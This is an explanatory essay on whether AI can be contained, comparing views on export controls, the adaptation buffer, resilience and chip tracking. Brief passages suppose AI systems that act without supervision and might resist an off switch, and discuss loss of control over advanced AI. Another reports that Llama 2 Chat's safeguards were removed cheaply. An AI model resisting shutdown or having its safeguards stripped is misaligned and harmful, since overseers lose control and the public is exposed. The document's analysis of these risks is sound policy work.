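# Is AI easier or harder to contain than earlier general-purpose technologies?

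## What it means to contain a technology

Containing a technology means being able to slow, limit or stop its development or spread. Steam power and computing both spread across most of the world despite attempts to hold them back. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a similarly wide range of uses, but its costs are unusual because a leading AI model may cost hundreds of millions of dollars to make and almost nothing to copy. The high cost of making a model might allow a handful of governments and companies to keep control of the technology, but the low cost of copying one could prevent them from doing so.

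The first of those prices is the cost of developing a leading system from scratch. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from over 100 experts, puts it at hundreds of millions of dollars. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, has a closer estimate for one model, Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It estimates that training took 246 million hours of work on Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $2 an hour, that comes to $490 million. Epoch AI relied largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague, so the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower.

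The money buys a file. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consists of 175 billion numbers that take up roughly 700 gigabytes on disc, according to Our World in Data. Most developers of the leading models no longer publish their models' size, but a file ten times as large would still fit on a single big hard drive.

### Three degrees of containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, made containment the theme of his book *The Coming Wave*. In Marketplace's *It's imperative* (2023), an interview about the book, he described containment as always being able to slow down or completely stop any technology at any point in its development or deployment. *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) gives the definition as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" at any stage.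 Suleyman adds that in some circumstances it means preventing a technology from proliferating, or spreading to more actors, including those that others want to keep from having it.

This defines an ability, so a technology's spread does not by itself show that containment failed, since perhaps nobody tried. Read strictly, the definition is also very demanding, because few technologies in wide use could still be closed down. Suleyman does not seem to intend the strict reading. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (2023), he warns against picturing a magic box that seals a technology away, and prefers the image of guardrails. It therefore makes sense to ask how much containment is possible, and there are at least three degrees.

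Delay is the mildest form of containment. A government or company postpones when a capability first appears, or when others get it. Suleyman thinks this much is achievable. A review of his book in *Issues in Science and Technology* quotes him as writing that people can slow the wave of new technology for a while and "in some areas", perhaps with the help of export controls.

A stronger form of containment limits who has the technology. Nuclear weapons, which only a few states have, are the standard example. Stopping the technology is stronger still, and means that nobody develops it or that those who already use it give it up. Governments managed something like this with CFCs, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, partly because cheaper and safer substitutes existed.

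A policy that achieves one degree of containment may not achieve another. An export ban on AI chips might delay a rival country by a year or two without limiting the models it eventually builds. A company might restrict its model to approved customers indefinitely without slowing a competitor that is building its own. Stopping a technology altogether requires its leading developers to hold back too, and they usually have the most to lose by doing so.

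Suleyman also requires that the controls avert catastrophe without being so invasive that they "invite a dystopia". A scheme that worked only through constant surveillance of everyone with a computer would fail this standard, no matter how few models leaked.

### General-purpose technologies

*General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) shaped much of how economists think about steam, electricity and computing. It defines a general-purpose technology as one that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. The electric motor is an example, since factories had to be rethought around it before they gained much from it.

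Each of these traits makes a technology harder to contain. Wide use creates many customers who would resent a restriction. Continued improvement usually lowers the price, and follow-on inventions give more industries a reason to want the technology. Suleyman likewise argues that the more uses a technology has, the harder it is to contain, and contrasts nuclear weapons, which have one purpose, with computers, which have any number.

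"General-purpose AI" is a slightly different idea. Bengio and colleagues use the phrase for models and systems that can do many kinds of task, such as summarising text, generating images and writing code. It describes what the software can do rather than its place in the economy, though the two tend to go together. They report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

### Training, running and releasing a model

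An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text, images or other data, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. According to Bengio and colleagues, the first stage of training, which uses the most computing power, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Further training refines the model for particular uses.

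Inference means giving a finished model an input and having it compute an output. Running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, but a company with millions of users must run many copies. Compute is the processing power used for training or inference. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication.

Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it, so containment depends heavily on whether the developer releases the weights. The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights and lets users reach the model over the internet, as OpenAI does with GPT-5. It can refuse a customer, watch for misuse, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its model R1. Users can then adapt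 the model freely and keep their data on their own machines. They can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the downloaded copies or stop people from using them.

A hosted model's abilities can still spread, because another developer can collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation.

### Seven questions for comparing technologies

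Suleyman lists nine questions for judging how containable a technology is. Some concern the harm it could do, such as whether it favours attackers over defenders. The seven questions below cover only how hard a technology is to hold back, and they apply to steam engines as well as AI models.

1. Does it need a scarce, visible physical input? An inspector can count and track uranium or chips. An idea or a file is much harder to find, and taking one copy away leaves the others where they were.

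2. What does the first unit cost? A high cost keeps most would-be makers out. For AI, the usual figure is the cost of the final training run, and it omits a lot. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs of models that it released. Experiments and other research took most of the rest.

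3. How many can produce it? A government can bargain with a few producers, or inspect them, in a way that it cannot with thousands. Suleyman told Marketplace in 2023 that only 20 organisations in the world could train really powerful models.

4. What does a copy cost? A second steam engine took nearly as much iron and labour as the first. A second copy of a program takes neither.

5. How fast does the cost of reproduction fall? Reproduction here means building an equivalent from scratch, without access to the original. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories with 93% accuracy: training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

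6. How much depends on skilled people? A rival may have the money and the machines and still lack engineers who know how to use them. Such knowledge travels more slowly than a file, though it does travel when people change jobs or publish.

7. How broad is the demand? Every additional group of buyers is a group with a motive to lobby against controls or smuggle around them. States count among the buyers, and Suleyman observes that it is harder to refuse a technology that promises a large strategic advantage.

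Some of the questions matter more than others, and there is no obvious way to combine the answers. A technology with one severe bottleneck may be easier to contain than one with several mild bottlenecks.

### The frontier and a fixed capability

For AI, the answers to the second and fifth questions seem to contradict each other, but they concern different costs. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that the cost of training whichever models were best at the time had grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016, doubling roughly every nine months. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen, as it did for the photograph-sorting program, which became more than 99% cheaper in four years.

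Pilz and colleagues relate performance to investment, in simplified notation, as *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Here *i* is the money a developer invests in training, *H* converts that money into compute at current hardware prices, and *A* converts the compute into performance, *p*, using current algorithms. As hardware and algorithms improve, the investment needed to reach a given performance falls, so more actors can afford it. The performance that a given investment buys also rises, for the richest developers as well as everyone else. If the richest developers also raise their spending, as they have, they move further ahead even as others reach the leaders' earlier performance.

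Performance in this model means something measurable, such as a test score. What an AI system can do in the world is harder to measure, and a new ability can appear quite suddenly while the score rises slowly. The formula therefore predicts the direction of change more reliably than the date when any particular ability will become cheap.

Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, distinguishes two policy targets in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. A frontier target concerns the most capable models at a given time, whatever they can do. A government has a frontier target if it wants to limit how many players can build the giant computing clusters needed to train those models. A fixed-capability target concerns any model with a set level of ability. One of Toner's examples is the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid.

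The distinction matters because a government could achieve one goal and fail entirely at the other. It might confine the frontier to three companies for a decade while the power-grid capability spreads from those companies to their competitors and eventually to anyone with a good home computer. Whether that would count as containment depends on what the government wanted to prevent.

### Three views

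One view is that nobody can contain AI at any level for long, because useful technologies get cheaper and spread. Suleyman comes close to this view, though he also insists that containment is necessary. Toner defends a second view, that control is realistic only at the frontier and only for a time, since each capability soon becomes too cheap to control. A third view is that states can contain AI more widely through the chips it depends on. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments track advanced AI chips much as they track fissile material, and guard the weights of the most advanced models, to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

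## The case that AI cannot be contained

The argument that nobody can contain AI for long is based on the history of technology. Suleyman and Bhaskar, in *The Coming Wave* (2023), argue that useful inventions follow one pattern: people want them, makers compete to supply them, the price falls and the technology spreads. In *Containment for AI* (2024), Suleyman calls this a "seemingly immutable law". One of his examples is the printing press, of which Europe had one in the 1440s and around 1,000 fifty years later. He thinks AI will inevitably spread in the same way.

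Suleyman and his co-author Bhaskar, a writer and publisher, argue that technology spreads because of people's motives, not by some force of its own. They name four: rivalry between great powers, a research culture that rewards publication, profit, and ego. A government could in theory restrain its own scientists and companies, but it would still fear that a rival government would go ahead without it.

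### Four features that weaken control

Steam engines and telephones also followed this pattern. Suleyman and Bhaskar think AI will be harder to control than earlier technologies because of four features, which it shares with synthetic biology, the engineering of living things.

They call the first asymmetry, meaning that a small group can have an effect far out of proportion to its size. A serious threat to a state used to require an army or an arms industry, which other states could see. If a program on a laptop is enough, a control that keeps AI from 99% of dangerous users may still miss one who can cause a disaster.

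AI also changes faster than the rules for it, which the book calls hyper-evolution. Software improves week by week, while a law takes years to draft and pass. The European Union proposed its AI Act in 2021. In *The AI power paradox* (2023), Suleyman and the political scientist Ian Bremmer noted that the act would not apply in full before 2026, and that the models would have changed beyond recognition by then.

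The third feature is the number of uses AI has, for which Suleyman and Bhaskar coin the word "omni-use". Bremmer and Suleyman give the example of a system that diagnoses diseases and might also be able to create one. Such a system has no separate harmful version for a regulator to ban, because the same file serves both purposes.

Finally, AI systems can increasingly act without supervision. Most controls on technology, such as driving licences, apply to the people who use it, so they are weaker when a system can take steps that nobody chose. Suleyman and Bhaskar want a reliable off switch, but they admit that nobody knows how to build one for a technology that might resist. Suleyman has since also used "containment" to mean keeping control of the AI system itself. As Microsoft's AI chief, he told Bloomberg that the company would stop developing any system that might "run away from us", according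 to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. This is a separate task from keeping a technology out of other people's hands, and a company could succeed at only one of them.

Khooshabeh and Underwood (2025), reviewing *The Coming Wave* for the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, observe that falling costs magnify all four features. Falling costs probably matter more to the argument than the features themselves. Asymmetry and autonomy mainly affect how much damage a failure of control would do, and the range of uses affects how many people would oppose control. The prediction that AI will spread anyway depends on it becoming cheap to copy and reproduce.

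### "Not possible" and "must be possible"

Most of *The Coming Wave* argues that containment will fail, but the last chapters argue that it has to succeed. When Marketplace suggested to Suleyman that he was arguing for containment while also calling it, to some extent, impossible, he answered "Yes, exactly." The two claims are compatible if the first applies only to present conditions. The book says containment is not possible "in our current world", and it ends with ten steps for changing that world.

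The first steps are the closest to the technology: a large safety research programme, audits of AI systems, and the use of chokepoints, which are stages of the supply chain with very few providers. Next, critics of AI should help to build it, companies should pursue a purpose besides profit, governments should license the developers of the most advanced systems, and rival states should negotiate treaties. The last steps are a research culture that admits its failures, a popular movement, and an effort to make all the other measures work together.

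Chokepoints have a modest role in this plan. Suleyman and Bhaskar's main example is the export controls on advanced chips that the United States imposed on China in October 2022. They want governments to use the delay these controls create to test the off switch, build defences, pass laws and form alliances. If governments do none of this, the delay achieves little.

Reviewers doubted that much of what Suleyman proposes would happen. Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs, in Issues in Science and Technology's *AI’s Wave* (2024), find many of the proposals naive. Suleyman compares his safety programme to the Apollo programme, and they reply that landing on the Moon, though daunting, was far more tractable than making AI safe across many countries. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, in a review for Air University Press, judges most of Suleyman's ten steps unattainable because of their cost and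 the bureaucracy they would need. If these reviewers are right, the book supports only the pessimistic view of containment.

Gregory's more damaging objection, in *The Coming Wave book review*, is that Suleyman uses "containment" in two senses. Suleyman means the complete removal of a technology when he says containment has always failed, but something close to regulation when he recommends it. Gregory thinks regulation is slow and imperfect but often works in the end. He cites guns, cars, chemical weapons and crossbows, all of which do less harm than they would without rules.

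Suleyman's position is consistent because he asks for guardrails rather than a complete stop, and in *Containment for AI* he calls containment only a "first critical step". But a history of failed attempts to stop technologies is therefore weak evidence that governments will fail at the more limited task he sets them.

### The case against nonproliferation

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also doubt that anyone can stop AI from spreading, and they think trying would be a mistake. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, treats AI as a technology like electricity or the internet, which may transform society but only over decades and under human control. They oppose nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences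 for developers and bans on open-weight models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's first objection is practical, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and many organisations publish their code, data and methods. Training a leading model is expensive, but states and very rich companies can afford it, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost for everyone else. Malicious developers can ignore a licensing rule, so governments would have to watch the data centres where training happens. They would have to watch more places as training became cheaper, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the measures to become steadily more draconian.

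They also argue that nonproliferation would be harmful even where it worked. It would leave fewer companies in the market, so more products would depend on the same few models and share their flaws. Computer worms spread so widely in the 2000s partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Fewer researchers would have the access they need to study the models' safety. A government that relied on keeping AI scarce would also tend to neglect its other defences, leaving it badly exposed if someone leaked a model's weights.

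They prefer a policy of resilience, which means limiting the damage people can do with AI, whoever has it. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they would rely on spam filters and secure browsers rather than on models that refuse to write persuasive messages, since a model cannot distinguish a fraud from an advertisement. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict dangerous materials. Such defences work equally well against attackers who do not use AI.

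In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan compare AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation was enormously expensive, but governments could enforce it because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They write that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, a claim that supporters of chip controls dispute. Kapoor and Narayanan consider export controls on chips modest and defensible, but they don't think the controls keep dangerous capabilities from the public, because open-weight models are at most a few months behind the leading models.

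They acknowledge two weaknesses in their position. Resilience requires hospitals, software companies, legislators and many government agencies to act, and they concede that the American government has a poor record at this kind of work. They also accept that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, and that encouraging open models could make such an AI harder to control. Much of their case therefore depends on AI being a normal technology. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects that premise but allows that their policy conclusions may still be correct, because a country facing an abnormal technology has the most to lose by slowing its own defences.

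### One release is enough

Bremmer and Suleyman argue the pessimistic view most plainly. Anyone can copy a released model, so it can spread everywhere. They think a single malign model could "wreak havoc" and conclude that AI governance "can have no gaps". Rules in one country are of little use if another has none. Chip controls come too late once a model exists, because running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Containment therefore has to hold for every copy in every country indefinitely, and one theft or release is enough to end it.

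Suppose *n* organisations each hold a model with some dangerous ability, and each has the same independent chance *q* of leaking or releasing it in any year. The probability that the model is still contained after *t* years is (1 − *q*)<sup>*nt*</sup>. With five organisations and a 5% chance for each (both figures are invented), that probability is 77% after one year and 8% after ten. As long as *q* stays above some fixed positive level, however low, the probability shrinks towards zero over time. The argument therefore succeeds against containment that is meant to be both total and permanent.

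Better security could still delay the first leak. In the same example, cutting each organisation's annual risk from 5% to 1% would raise the average wait from a little over four years to about twenty. A government might care a great deal about that difference, even though containment would not be permanent.

Even without a leak, containment can end if another developer builds a model with the same ability, which security at the first company cannot prevent. If a rival needs nine months to catch up, even perfect security contains the ability for only nine months. This is why the length of the delay matters so much to Kapoor and Narayanan, who put it at a few months. In 2023, Bremmer and Suleyman expected a longer delay, with open-source models matching the leading ones after two or three years.

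Even a few months can help defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run. The benefit probably depends on how quickly each defender can act. A large software company can repair a serious flaw within months, but the schools, hospitals and power grids that Kapoor and Narayanan describe as under-defended may take much longer to install the repair.

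The "one leak" argument applies to a fixed capability. When someone leaked Meta's Llama-1 in 2023, within days of its launch, Meta lost control of that model but not of its next one. A developer that keeps producing better models, and keeps them secure, could stay ahead despite a series of leaks.

The claim that a single release is enough to cause havoc needs separate support, because it assumes that nobody can defend against what the model does. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that assumption. They agree with Bremmer and Suleyman that copies will spread, so they want governments to prepare for this rather than try to close every gap. Khooshabeh and Underwood agree that no state can contain AI alone, but conclude that states should give up some sovereignty to cooperate.

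### Is the wave a good model of history?

Mitcham and Fuchs write that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. It suggests that a technology arrives everywhere at once and that people can only ride it or drown. Worley complains that the book leaves out gradual adaptation, and Gregory says its examples are cherry-picked.

Suleyman's choice of examples is a serious problem for his law. He draws it from foundational technologies such as the plough, the printing press and the telephone, and a technology becomes foundational only by spreading. One that governments or guilds had suppressed early would not be on the list. The list can therefore show that many technologies spread despite resistance, but not how often resistance works.

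The wave metaphor also conflates a technology's availability with its use, which Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish. Factories, for instance, took decades to benefit from electric power. If AI follows the same course, governments will have much longer to shape its use than the metaphor suggests.

The best reply is that the case against containment does not need the metaphor. It needs only strong demand, cheap copies and falling costs, regardless of what happened with the plough. Slow adoption also does little to contain misuse because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, an attacker does not have to reorganise a factory before using a model to cause harm.

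### What would count against this view

A law that technologies "ultimately" spread has no deadline, so no period of successful containment could refute it. Some of its supporters' forecasts are easier to test. Suleyman told Marketplace in 2023 that within a decade 200 million people would probably be able to train really powerful models, up from the 20 organisations he counted then. If the number is still in the hundreds in 2033, he will have been badly wrong about the speed of the spread, which is what matters most for containment.

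Better evidence against the pessimists would be a dangerous ability that many people wanted but only its first developers had for five years or more, especially if well-funded rivals had tried and failed to reproduce it. It would also help if the cost of reproducing a given ability stopped falling, or if the United States and China both kept to a limit that put each of them at a disadvantage, because the pessimists assume that rivals won't restrain themselves. A few years without a major leak would prove much less. If five organisations each had a 1% annual risk of a major leak, there would be a 78% chance of no such leak for five years, even though one would be nearly certain in the long run.

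Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to nonproliferation, but resilience may come too slowly. Suppose a dangerous ability spreads within months, as they expect, and a year later most hospitals and power companies have still not repaired the flaws it exposes. Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right about nonproliferation, but governments would have good reason to value even a short delay more highly than the two of them do.

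## The case that only the frontier can be held back, and only for a time

Toner agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that governments cannot keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands for long. But she thinks they can hold back the frontier for a while, and that even a short delay is valuable if they use it to prepare. She argued this in 2025 in reply to *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to keep such abilities away from terrorists indefinitely.

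She accepts most of their reasoning. AI is getting better at coding and scientific research, and could eventually make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new disease. Some groups would try, and nobody can reliably stop them at present. A single success could kill thousands or even millions of people. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must prevent the models from spreading.

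Toner argues that the best model costs more to train each year, while matching any past model costs less. She writes that a task requiring a world-class computing cluster can often be done a couple of years later on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip. A government that controls large clusters can therefore keep some control of the frontier, because the next leading model will need a large cluster too. But its control over any particular ability weakens every year. Export controls won't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, though they might limit how many countries or companies can assemble hundreds of thousands.

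Terrorism is a fixed-capability problem, because someone who wants to hack a power grid needs only a model good enough to do it. Toner, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects that a regime to keep that capability scarce would threaten freedom and fail anyway.

### How leaders stay ahead while others catch up

Pilz and colleagues attribute both parts of this pattern to the same improvements in algorithms and hardware. They describe an access effect, in which a given level of performance becomes cheaper to reach, and a performance effect, in which a given budget achieves higher performance.

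They illustrate this with three developers whose budgets stay fixed: one that spends heavily to lead the field, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can train a model with some ability X. One round of efficiency gains lets the biggest spender do so, a second lets the company do so, and a third lets the individual do so. By then the biggest spender can train a model far beyond X and is still ahead of the other two.

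In practice, the leading developers also raise their budgets and keep their discoveries secret. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. This secrecy slows the access effect for everyone else, at least until an employee takes the knowledge to another company or a rival makes the same discovery.

The pattern has two exceptions, and both reduce the protection that comes from controlling the frontier. The first is a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had almost no room to improve and others could catch up. A dangerous ability might have a ceiling too. If a model can already guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, a better model may add little. The leaders would then have no superior version to use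 in defence, though they could still run many more copies than an attacker.

Small specialised models are the other exception. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth as much as GPT-3. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could play a crucial role in developing biological weapons. A government that monitored only the largest training runs would miss them.

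### The adaptation buffer

If a dangerous ability is going to spread anyway, people can use the time before it does to prepare. Toner calls this time the adaptation buffer. It begins when people can see clearly what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models with that ability are widely available.

She suggests that governments use the buffer to prepare for hacking by training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery from major attacks, and encouraging software companies to build the best models' abilities into widely used security products before attackers have those abilities. For biological attacks, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring for outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and investing in vaccines that work against many strains. She is not an expert in either field and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

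Many of these measures involve no AI. Toner thinks using the best models to defend against weaker ones will work to some extent in some cases, but she treats it as one part of the preparation. Her position therefore differs from the view that controlling the frontier is enough because this defense will always work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already urged more attention to adaptation, as a complement to measures that change what AI systems can do.

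Toner gives two ways to lengthen the buffer. The first is to delay its end through limited, targeted efforts against proliferation. Leading companies already keep their newest models private, and openly available equivalents arrive months or years later. She thinks this lag is worth having and does not mind if people call it nonproliferation.

The second is to start earlier by forecasting dangerous abilities better. AI companies have begun running trials to measure how much their models help people make biological weapons. OpenAI reported in the documentation for Deep Research, a research tool, that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

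The buffer could last longer than the frontier lead if a good enough forecast allowed it to begin before any model has the ability. It could also be much shorter. Pilz and colleagues note that developers may overlook a dangerous ability in testing, so that it is discovered only once the model is in wide use. If the weights were public by then, there would be no buffer.

Toner accepts that the strategy may fail. If AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international crises, she thinks the world's chances are poor. The strategy could also fail against a single threat, if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, or if the operators of critical infrastructure find their security extremely hard to overhaul.

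She also excludes the risk that people lose control of an advanced AI system. Societies have long experience of adapting to bad people getting more powerful tools, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than humans.

This exclusion leaves a large gap in the case for frontier control. Pilz and colleagues observe that if a leading developer realises its new model is uncontrollable and shelves it, rising efficiency will still enable more and more developers to build one like it. The leading companies could agree to pause, but a pause works best while only a few of them can build such a model, and a longer one might require global coordination and strict oversight of computing power. Loss of control would therefore start as a problem at the frontier, where control is most feasible, and become a problem of controlling a fixed level of capability, which Toner thinks fails.

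### Why controls wear out

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), published by RAND, an American research organisation, presents an economic model of how controls decay. Each actor compares what an AI capability is worth to it with what it would cost to acquire, so more actors find the capability worth having as the cost falls. The governing regime, meaning the governments and rules that control access, tolerates only a limited amount of access and has to deter or stop everyone else. This burden grows as the gap widens between the access people want and the access the regime tolerates. Controls can therefore weaken even if nobody changes the policy.

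A simplified model shows how quickly this can happen. Let *c* be the cost of acquiring a capability, *N*(*c*) the number of actors who would pay at least that much, *T* the number whom the regime accepts as users, and *k* the yearly cost of keeping one other actor from acquiring it. The regime survives as long as *k*(*N*(*c*) − *T*) stays within its yearly budget. Suppose, using invented figures, that ten actors would pay for the capability at the start and the regime accepts five of them. The cost of acquiring it halves every year, and each halving doubles the number who would pay. If *k* is $1 million and the budget is $500 million a year, the regime fails in the sixth year.

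In this example, an export control that doubled the cost of acquiring the capability would postpone the failure by one year, and doubling the enforcement budget would postpone it by about as long. Slowing the rise in enforcement costs as the number of actors grows would gain far more time. If policing 100 actors cost only ten times as much as policing one, and policing 10,000 only a hundred times as much, the original budget would last more than fourteen years.

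Sytsma reaches similar conclusions in general terms. Export controls and rules on access to cloud computing change the decision only for actors who find the capability barely worth its price. A rich state will pay the higher price, and someone with little use for the capability would not have bought it anyway. These controls gain governments a limited period, which they can extend by investing in enforcement whose costs rise slowly as the number of actors grows.

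In Sytsma's model, a regime fails only if three conditions hold at once. Policy can influence two of them, so a government could save its regime by preventing either one. But he expects export controls and similar tools to provide only temporary containment.

Making access more expensive or difficult can also backfire. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) concerns the choice between governed channels, which society can monitor, and ungoverned ones, which it cannot. A policy that changes how expensive or difficult one channel is relative to the other may steer users towards the governed channels, make little difference, or speed up uncontrolled proliferation. For instance, if strict identity checks made hosted models a nuisance to use, some customers might switch to open-weight models that nobody monitors. A government trying to contain a capability may therefore have good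 reason to keep supervised access cheap and easy.

### When defences take longer than the lead

A lead is useless if the defences take longer to build than the lead lasts. The best Chinese models, which most of their developers let anyone download, are about six and a half months behind the best American ones, according to the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *China's AI runs on American chips*. Most of the projects on Toner's list would take much longer. A power company may need years to replace old control systems, and researchers have been trying to develop a universal flu vaccine for decades.

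Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, makes the objection precise for a policy that gives selected defenders a model before the public gets it. The head start helps only if they finish deploying their protection before adversaries obtain an adequate substitute, and before the public release. Both the deployment time and the adversaries' time are random in the model, each with a constant chance of ending at any moment. The probability of a useful head start is then

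*d*/(*d* + *s*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*d* + *s*)*w*</sup>),

where *w* is the number of years before public release, *d* is one divided by the average deployment time in years, and *s* is one divided by the adversaries' average time to a substitute. Commey's baseline for that last average is about 1.05 years, an assumption and not a measurement. It gives these probabilities:

| Average time to deploy defences | Public release after 6 months | Public release after 2 years | No public release |
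|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 52% | 68% | 68% |
| 1 year | 32% | 50% | 51% |
| 3 years | 12% | 24% | 26% |

Withholding the model for longer soon stops helping, because adversaries get their own substitute. Faster deployment by defenders helps a great deal. Defenders who need six months on average to deploy have a slightly better chance with a six-month head start than those who need a year have with a two-year head start. For defenders who need three years, the odds are poor even if the developer never releases the model.

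Withholding a model can also delay defenders more than adversaries. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may be able to steal the model's weights, train its own model on the outputs or use a foreign equivalent, while a small hospital can do none of these. In Commey's baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of obtaining a substitute within a year, compared with 50% for ordinary defenders.

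Each of the four release policies in Commey's model, from controlled access to almost unrestricted open weights, comes out best under some assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that developers should release everything. Opportunistic attackers gain most from a public release because they have few other routes to the ability, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. The novice who wants to hack a power grid is probably closer to the opportunistic attacker than to the state agency, so the result is compatible with the kind of delay that Toner favours. It is less reassuring for a government mainly worried about other states.

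### Controls that outlast the models

The best reply to the objection is that some controls keep working after the models have spread, because they apply to the other things an attacker needs. Defenders therefore do not have to finish everything before the lead ends. Pilz and colleagues give the example of biological weapons. A model may supply the knowledge to make a pathogen, but the attacker still needs laboratory equipment and often synthetic DNA. A company that screens its DNA orders can refuse a dangerous one regardless of which model the customer used.

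Sytsma makes these inputs the main long-term target because they may remain scarce and governable when the models no longer are. He recommends using the time gained from export controls to develop safeguards around them. A screening rule would be useful even if it were not complete within six months, because it would keep stopping attackers for years.

This reply is much stronger for biology than for hacking. A hacker needs a computer, an internet connection and a target with flawed software. Computers and internet connections are everywhere, and fixing the flaws is the slow repair work that the objection was about. Even in biology, the controls would weaken if the equipment became cheap and common enough for attackers to make their own DNA.

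Some abilities may also have no adequate defence. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might fail to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. For abilities that favour the attacker this heavily, they advise governments to prepare ways to restrict proliferation. Governments would then be trying to contain a fixed capability after all, an effort that Toner expects to become less effective and more intrusive every year.

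In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that policymakers who neglect to invest in resilience may be forced into extraordinary measures such as nonproliferation, which would be more onerous and less effective.

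## The case that controlling chips can contain AI more widely

Supporters of chip controls reject Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. They point to the specialised chips used for training, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and power. If governments can track those chips, they may be able to decide who develops advanced AI and how far that development goes.

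### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that four properties make compute easier to govern than anything else that goes into AI.

The computing clusters needed for leading models are large enough to detect. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and data centres of this kind usually show up on satellite images. A state could try to hide one underground or inside a factory. Satellite images don't show what the chips are computing, so detection is only a first step.

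Compute is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. It is also quantifiable, because inspectors can count chips of known speed and work out how large a model a cluster could train in a given time. Its supply chain is concentrated. TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML sells.

Once someone has published data, algorithms or weights, nobody can recall them, and any number of people can use them at once, whereas a chip that is busy with one calculation is unavailable for another. Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties but give no "high" ratings to data, algorithms or skilled people. They rate trained models "high" only for concentration, because so few organisations make the best ones. A trained model is as hard to detect as any other file.

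Chip controls are better suited to restricting training than use, because running one copy of a finished model may take only a few dozen chips, which could be anywhere. Controls on training could also leave nearly all computing unaffected, since only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022 was a data-centre AI chip.

### Tracking chips like uranium

Hendrycks and colleagues apply the comparison with uranium to terrorist groups and small pariah states, which they call rogue actors. They want governments to track every high-end AI chip by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and confirming that owners have decommissioned obsolete chips. New firmware, the software built into a chip, could help by reporting the chip's location.

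They combine this with two other measures, because a group that stole a finished model would not need the chips required to train one. Developers would have to protect their model weights from hackers and disloyal employees, and build in safeguards that detect and refuse malicious requests.

Most of this plan doesn't apply to open-weight models, and Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from one, Meta's Llama 2 Chat, with $200 and a single chip. The plan can therefore contain a dangerous ability only if developers don't release the weights of any model that has it.

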